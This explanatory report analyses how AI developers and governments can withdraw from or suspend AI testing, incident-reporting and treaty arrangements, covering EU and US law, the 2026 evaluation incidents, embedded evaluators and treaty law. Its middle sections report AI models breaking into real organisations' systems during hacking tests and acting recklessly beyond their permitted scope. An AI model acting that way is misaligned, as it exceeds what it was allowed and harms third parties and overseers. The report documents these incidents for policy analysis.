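These duties still apply to Larkfield even though it was the victim, and the theft may lead the Commission to ask whether its security was adequate. The Commission can fine Larkfield only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so it should not be able to fine Larkfield for the theft if the company had taken proper precautions and a capable attacker still got through. It could still fine Larkfield for concealing what had happened.

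Other laws could require a report whether or not Larkfield withdraws from the code. If the thieves also took personal data, EU data protection law normally gives Larkfield 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. A company listed in the United States must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can delay that disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

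### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

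Neither law has an exception for a developer that has been attacked, but the definition of an incident can still exempt some attacks from reporting. In California, the theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Larkfield would not have to report the theft of its weights there while the thieves left the model unused. The bill that New York's legislature first passed expressly covered thefts that increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law, so it probably has the same gap.

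SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to stop using outside testers without disclosing it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks.

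If Larkfield stopped giving its evaluators access after a leak, it could stay within the law by amending its framework, but readers of its next report could see the change. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, far below the €72 million maximum Larkfield faces in Europe.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A developer under an annual audit duty could dismiss an auditor that had leaked its secrets, but it would need to find another.

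Two California bills concern the organisations that certify or audit AI. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would give developers a legal defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage if a state-approved body had certified their models. A developer could decline certification or give it up, but would then not have this defence, even if it had withdrawn because of an attack. AB 1405, as the state Assembly passed it that year, would create a register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. A developer could use that channel to report an auditor's leak instead of ending audits altogether. Neither version would require developers to undergo an audit.

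### Whether leaving the market is a complete exit

The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market. If Larkfield stopped selling there, it would generally have no duties to the Commission for later models. It could still be fined for breaches committed while it sold there, until the limitation period ran out. It also could not take back any model weights it had published for anyone to download.

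The official's reading of the Act would make it even harder for a developer to avoid legal duties by withdrawing. If an escaped model's effect on the EU market is enough to bring its developer under the Act, a developer that sells nothing in Europe might be covered when its agents break into a European company. But the official was discussing companies that do sell there, and a court might not apply the same reading to those that don't.

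Closing a sales office would achieve less in California, because SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, whether or not they sell them. To escape the law, Larkfield would have to stop training at that scale, or move its work elsewhere and argue that the state could no longer regulate it. New York's Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer with research staff there cannot escape it just by withdrawing its product. Leaving the market is therefore the only way to end some statutory duties, and in several cases it would not end all of them.

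### When the government removes the duty

A duty can also disappear without any developer withdrawing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the commerce secretary to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, the results of adversarial tests, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

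Until the government set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not completed it when the administration changed.

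President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He did not need a vote in Congress because the order was an executive act. Developers could still share the same information voluntarily but were no longer required to. Repealing SB 53 or the AI Act would require legislation, so the duties in these laws are harder to remove, but legislatures can still change them. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, though the consolidated text keeps the duties on general-purpose models.

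Congress can weaken an arrangement by letting a law expire, such as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act protects companies that share information about cyber threats with one another or the government, chiefly by limiting lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure under freedom-of-information law, but it does not require them to share anything. It would normally cover a warning about hackers trying to steal model weights, but it would not cover a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen, because that finding is not about a cyber threat.

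The law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and in early February extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies that share information after that date are protected only if another extension covers them. Under the law's expiry clause, information shared while it was in force stays protected. A lapse therefore mainly discourages new sharing, and a company's lawyers might advise against sharing more even if its engineers want to continue.

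State duties face a similar threat from federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of those laws.

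An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. Developers must obey California's SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Congress does not appear to have passed a general pre-emption law by October 2026. If it passed one without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would no longer have to report to California or New York, but those selling in Europe would still have to report to the AI Office.

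## What developers and governments did after the incidents of 2026

No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn outright from a testing or audit arrangement after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability for a few weeks, then resumed them on stricter terms. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave some outside evaluators wider access, but kept a say over what those evaluators could publish. CAISI published less than before. Its partnership with Anthropic continued through the early months of the company's bitter dispute with the Department of War, and probably after that.

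### What the developers suspended

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It stopped all its tests of hacking ability the same day, after finding runs in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved a test environment built by Irregular, an outside security firm. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

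Outside testing had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the halt lasted at most 39 days. In the meantime, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to disconnecting the test environment from the internet by default and checking before every evaluation that it is disconnected. It also asked them to commit to telling the model which targets it may attack, and to monitoring each run in real time so that they can stop any that goes out of bounds.

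Anthropic both set the condition for lifting this suspension and decided when its partners had met it. A small evaluator that could not afford real-time monitoring might lose access even though Anthropic had not withdrawn from any arrangement.

Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their own work, including reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The table draws on Anthropic's account, ABC News, and Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

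| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models | From 23 July until 31 August at the latest |
| Anthropic's in-house tests of the same kind | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, though some had still not resumed on 31 August |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most advanced models | Open-ended when OpenAI announced it in September |

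The developer made the decision in every case. Only the first halt suspended an arrangement with outsiders. The others slowed the developers' own work, and a company can stop training for a month without reducing an evaluator's access. News reports often call both kinds of halt a "pause", but OpenAI's training halts were neither a retreat from testing nor evidence of openness.

Google and Meta also had models break into other companies' systems during tests at Irregular, and ABC News lists no suspension by either. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's case involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. None of the three developers is on record as having dropped Irregular. Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular, thanked it, and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were Anthropic's alone.

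A government tester, UK AISI, reported a similar accident on 4 August: Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. UK AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas the connection at Irregular had been a mistake. Anthropic did not ban such tests in response, but when an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, it now works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

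A month after that accident, UK AISI lost access to Anthropic's newest model. The reported cause was a White House request unrelated to the accident, not a decision by Anthropic to punish the institute. The order of events is therefore poor evidence of why a developer restricts access.

### Outside investigations of the incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had both published analyses by 1 September, alongside OpenAI's own report.

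Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents, and the two can extend the agreement by mutual consent. Anthropic explained in a longer assessment in September that METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

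In August, before METR's investigation began, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for it and found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Without an outside investigator to prepare for, it might not have found the fourth break-in for months, if at all.

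Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly treated the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed. Within about two months, a developer apparently reporting in good faith had revised both the number of incidents and their cause. An evaluator that had withdrawn in August would have been relying on the earlier account.

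### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Some developers had already given outsiders substantial access before the summer's incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could include a company's secrets only with its approval. The incidents therefore sped up a change that had already started, and it is hard to say how much of the later access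 is due to them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
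|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and length | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI must hear of substantive talks with employees it has not approved in advance | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
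| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for METR. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, which may become an evaluator.

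OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management cannot keep an embarrassing result to itself. Transluce takes no payment for the work, which makes it freer to criticize OpenAI.

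The rule on conversations with employees is a more serious limit. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits in public as an essential part of the pilot.

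Several researchers consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, said the company was quietly walking the promise back. By then, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees.

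OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved. When it announced the assessments, OpenAI cited the White House Accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not the pledge. He also regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

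The critics are right that the programme offers less than Altman promised, though four months inside a developer is still far more access than most evaluators have had. His pledge had no agreed text, so OpenAI could scale it back without breaking or leaving an agreement. The fixed terms also allow OpenAI to end access without formally withdrawing. Transluce's pilot ends in mid-January, and a fuller assessment is planned for early 2027, but the details are not final. If relations soured before then, OpenAI could decline to arrange the second assessment.

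By early December, Anthropic had outside staff working in its offices, and METR had published one assessment based on a high level of access. OpenAI had signed agreements, and Transluce's team was due to start. No report from OpenAI's embedded programme was due for some time.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR's published assessment covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It appeared on 5 November, so the work must have begun by 20 August, weeks before the September pledge. METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

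METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

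Two weeks earlier, METR had published a smaller review under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any passage or vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing.

The evaluators with weaker rights therefore published an uncut text, while those with stronger rights published a heavily cut one, probably because the smaller review contained few secrets. An evaluator who sees more will see more that the company wants to keep private, so wider access does not necessarily lead to fuller publication. The number of redactions is a poor measure of a developer's openness. A better one is whether the evaluator can say that something is missing and whether the missing part affects the conclusion, as METR could.

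In May CAISI was still conducting evaluations and had published one of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It is unclear whether any of the year's incidents prompted this.

An embedded evaluator can tell readers that a developer has removed evidence, but if CAISI publishes nothing, readers do not know whether an evaluation took place. A developer that had started sending CAISI weaker or later versions of its models would also be harder to catch. The government still gets the information in both cases, so the public, other developers and foreign governments lose more than American officials do.

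### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Most of the incidents so far involved harm by a developer's own model, but Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of War in 2026 is closer to retaliation by a partner. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company challenged the designation in court.

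CAISI seems to have continued its testing. When it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, a spokesperson told Axios that its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Anthropic had therefore renegotiated its testing terms with one part of the government while it was fighting another. Both agreements still appear to be memoranda of understanding. If so, Anthropic stayed even though it could probably have left without breaking a contract.

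A spokesperson's statement is weak evidence, since it shows that the partnership still existed but not how many models Anthropic submitted or how early. There was reason to expect friction inside CAISI as well, because its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days.

In June, export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market. This brought the conflict closer to CAISI, because its parent, the Commerce Department, normally administers those controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, complaining that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

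Anthropic responded by cooperating with officials rather than ending its voluntary tests. The reported White House request in September implies that American agencies were still reviewing the company's new models before others could use them. Later that month Anthropic signed the White House Accord.

Anthropic had practical reasons to stay. Leaving would have deprived it of government expertise on dangerous capabilities and supported the claim that it was an unreliable supplier, without helping to lift the designation. A company with less to lose in Washington, or one whose test results the government had leaked, might decide differently. The case shows that a developer can keep a testing arrangement going through a serious dispute with the state, but not that developers generally will.

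### Why these cases do not establish a rule

Four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had a model break into someone else's systems, and none is known to have withdrawn from an arrangement as a result. If each had independently had a one-in-three chance of withdrawing, all four would still have stayed about one time in five (2/3 to the fourth power is roughly 0.2). The record of 2026 is therefore too small to rule out a substantial tendency to withdraw.

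The four decisions were not independent. Three of the developers had their incidents in tests run by the same firm. All four faced the same public alarm and administration, and Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had reported an attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced its assessors in the week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". The lawsuit and the newly signed Accord gave OpenAI strong reasons not to shut evaluators out, but those reasons may not apply after the next incident.

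Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. Google disclosed its three break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics portal in June. California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI. If that figure is roughly right, the cases with a documented response are a small and unrepresentative part of the total.

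Withdrawals are probably harder to see than incidents. Developers have every reason to announce that they have given an evaluator new access but no reason to announce that they have let a contract expire, and the evaluator may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A complete withdrawal in 2026 could easily have gone unnoticed if it was kept private.

The largest gap in the evidence is how a developer would respond if an evaluation or reporting arrangement itself led to the harm, since the events of 2026 show almost nothing about this. In nearly every case, the developer's own model did the damage, and inviting outsiders in was an obvious way to regain trust. No documented case involved thieves stealing a model from an evaluator or an official leaking test results to a competitor, either of which would give the developer a much stronger case for withdrawing.

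## The legal grounds on which a state can withdraw or suspend

A state can leave a non-binding arrangement at will, but it needs a legal ground to leave a treaty. After an attack, the treaty's exit clause is usually the safest ground, because these clauses rarely require a state to prove who was responsible. A state that instead suspends the treaty in response to a breach must be able to show that another party committed the breach.

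### Agreements without legal force

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They announced this in separate statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called them a dialogue on AI.

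A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the signed minutes of a foreign ministers' meeting were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments the ministers had accepted. The American and Chinese statements contain few such commitments. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date for the channel, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Either government could probably abandon the channel without breaching a legal duty.

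By 4 December, there was no public sign that the channel was working. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

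Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A state can deny having made an unwritten promise, so it hardly needs legal grounds to withdraw from one.

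Talks like these can also end without anyone withdrawing. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Switzerland in 2024, and that November their governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

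A government can instead suspend talks in protest. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful step like this "retorsion". A state needs no proof of wrongdoing to take such a step, so if a warning it sent through the incident channel leaked, it could stop using the channel the same day.

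Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects that how long the planned US-China AI incident channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he adds that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Until they agree, either side could stop sharing incident reports without formally withdrawing from the channel.

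Britain has similar arrangements with its allies, including a memorandum on AI safety that Australia announced in May 2026. Under it, the two countries' AI institutes aim to share information on risks and do joint research. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention exit terms or legal status. The memorandum is probably non-binding, as most are, so either country could presumably stop sharing information at will.

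The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* allows either government to end the September 2025 US–UK deal by written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. But the memorandum also disclaims any legally binding obligation, so a government that stopped cooperating immediately after giving notice would break only a political commitment.

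The United States reportedly paused its deal with Britain in December 2025 over trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax, and appears not to have given notice. Pausing was easy because the deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. The deal also covers the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI, so a tax dispute could in principle delay their joint work on testing AI models. It does not affect other agreements, however, so the two institutes could continue under the one their governments signed in April 2024.

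### The treaty's own exit clause

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the main rules on leaving a treaty. China, Russia and Britain are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 44 normally requires it to leave the whole treaty, so it cannot use a general exit clause to escape inspections while keeping the treaty's benefits unless the treaty or the other parties permit that.

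Many arms-control treaties contain a "supreme-interests clause", which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and to describe the events.

The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, without needing a court to agree first, because the clause applies "if it decides" that they are. The state must still act in good faith, and the other parties can dispute its stated reasons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that parties have disagreed about whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as they did over North Korea's. Governments that reject a withdrawal can continue to treat the state as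 bound, but they may be unable to get inspectors back in.

The extraordinary events need not be another party's fault. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union. It cited states and terrorist groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction, rather than a Russian breach. A state that did not know who had attacked its data centre could make a similar argument.

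A state can withdraw from some treaties without giving a reason. One is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 35, a party can denounce it at any time. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the Council received the notice, so a state whose notice arrived on 10 March would leave on 1 July.

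The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it appears not to have received them by the end of 2025. A state that has signed but not ratified the convention does not need to denounce it. Under the law of treaties, its only obligation is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

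The Council's convention would matter little after an attack. It does not provide for parties to inspect one another's data centres or models. It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless it can show that the negotiators intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then it must give at least twelve months' notice, which is too long for a government that believes inspectors are exposing its data centres to attack.

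### Material breach and the INF Treaty

Article 60 lets states respond to a "material breach" by another party. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The definition refers to the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, so a limited breach of an essential provision may qualify. Lawyers disagree about how serious the breach must be.

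If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may terminate it, or suspend all or part of it. An injured state has fewer options if there are more parties:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, can suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only in their relations with the offender.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
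- Any party can suspend its own duties if one breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because one state's secret rearmament undermines everyone else's reason for restraint.

A single injured state therefore cannot use Article 60 to withdraw from a multilateral treaty for good. It can only suspend.

The United States both suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and withdrew from it in 2019. Under this 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach over a cruise missile and gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia denied the breach.

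On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause and left on 2 August. Russia suspended its obligations in response.

The suspension freed the United States from its treaty obligations immediately, but it was lawful only if the accusation was correct. The withdrawal was slower but legally safer, because it would probably have stood even if the missile had turned out to comply with the treaty, provided that the United States had made the accusation in good faith. Until August, Russia could still have tried to save the treaty by giving up the missile, because a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect.

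The INF Treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so neither state had inspectors to expel. If an AI treaty still had inspections, a suspension for breach could stop them on its first day, months before any withdrawal took effect.

### Impossibility and changed circumstances

A state that has suffered an attack might try to rely on two other grounds, but both have strict conditions. Article 61 lets a state withdraw if something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, but only suspend if the loss is temporary. Article 62 applies if circumstances have changed fundamentally since the states made the treaty. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. A state cannot rely on either ground if its own breach caused the loss or change.

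The ICJ applied these conditions strictly in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. In May 1992 it announced that the treaty would end six days later.

The Court rejected Hungary's argument that it could no longer carry out the project, finding that any impossibility came from Hungary's own failure to build most of its share. Hungary also cited the end of communism, the project's weaker economic case and new environmental knowledge. The Court held that these changes had not radically transformed Hungary's duties, partly because the treaty allowed the two states to adapt the project. It added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

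Hungary's claim of material breach also failed. Czechoslovakia had been preparing to divert the river on its own, but the Court ruled that it broke the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. The treaty was therefore still in force. A state that leaves because it expects a breach, for instance after learning that a rival plans to misuse inspection data, could make the same mistake.

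Finke suggests that the doctrine of changed circumstances might apply to a treaty limiting AI if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This is doubtful because the doctrine covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating such a treaty today would expect outsiders to try to catch up. The same objection applies to invoking the doctrine after sabotage based on inspection data, since confidentiality rules in a treaty would show that its negotiators anticipated leaks.

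### Procedure and the duties that remain

A state that relies on breach, impossibility or changed circumstances must follow Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It has to notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and normally wait at least three months for objections. It can shorten the wait in cases of "special urgency", which might cover a continuing attack. If another party objects, the two must look for a settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, either can take most such disputes to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

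A contested exit could therefore take more than a year. The United States never accepted these procedures by treaty, but in the Danube case the ICJ said they broadly reflect customary law and a duty to act in good faith. A few days' notice would be hard to defend on that basis, except in an emergency.

Waiting is also risky, because under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state can lose the right to rely on a breach or changed circumstances if, once it knows the facts, it behaves as though the treaty continues as before. A government that readmits inspectors after discovering a leak should therefore state in writing that it reserves its rights.

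Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, withdrawal ends a state's duty to perform the treaty in future but does not affect rights and obligations already created by performing it. A state that leaked inspection data in March would remain responsible for the leak after withdrawing in June. It is less clear whether the state must keep protecting data it has not leaked, because doing so could count as future performance. A clause expressly extending the duty of confidentiality beyond the end of the treaty would remove this doubt.

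Suspension leaves more obligations in place than withdrawal does, because the states must still avoid anything that would obstruct a return to the treaty. A government that suspended inspections should therefore not destroy the inspectors' seals or records, which the inspectors would need to resume their work.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A "countermeasure" is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop or repair a wrong. The treaty remains in force while the injured state temporarily breaks one of its duties to the offender. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the limits on countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

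Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the offender to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. The countermeasure must be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and end once the offender complies. It cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

In the Danube case, Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the project, argued that the diversion of the river could be justified as a response to Hungary's breach. The Court disagreed. It found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

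A state can begin a countermeasure much sooner than it can withdraw, but it does so at its own risk. If it blames the wrong government, its refusal to admit inspectors is an ordinary breach of the treaty, and the other party may be entitled to respond.

A state can plead necessity without showing who caused the danger. It may break a duty if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, unless it helped to cause the danger or would seriously harm another state's essential interests. Hungary also argued necessity, but the Court found that the environmental danger was neither certain nor imminent enough. The Court also held that necessity does not end a treaty and excuses a failure to perform only while the danger lasts.

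### A sabotaged data centre

Suppose that ten fictional states have a treaty under which they inspect one another's large data centres. The treaty requires them to keep inspection data confidential, and its supreme-interests clause lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. On 10 April, inspectors employed by the government of Brennia visit the largest data centre in Averland and draw a plan of its cooling system. On 2 May, saboteurs wreck the system. Investigators find that the saboteurs used the inspectors' plan.

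| Averland's options | Brennia did it | A state outside the treaty did it | Attacker unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the exit clause | Yes, on three months' notice | Yes, on the same notice | Yes, on the same notice |
| Leave or suspend with everyone's consent | Yes, though Brennia could refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Leave if the treaty had no exit clause | Only if the treaty implies a right, and on twelve months' notice | The same | The same |
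| Rely on material breach | Yes, to suspend the treaty with Brennia; perhaps also with the others | Only if a party leaked the plan or helped the attacker | No, unless there is proof of who leaked the plan |
| Rely on impossibility | No withdrawal; perhaps a suspension of inspections at the wrecked site | The same | The same |
| Rely on changed circumstances | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
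| Refuse inspections as a countermeasure | Yes, against Brennia's inspectors | No | No |
| Plead necessity | For a short closure, if another attack is imminent | The same | The same |

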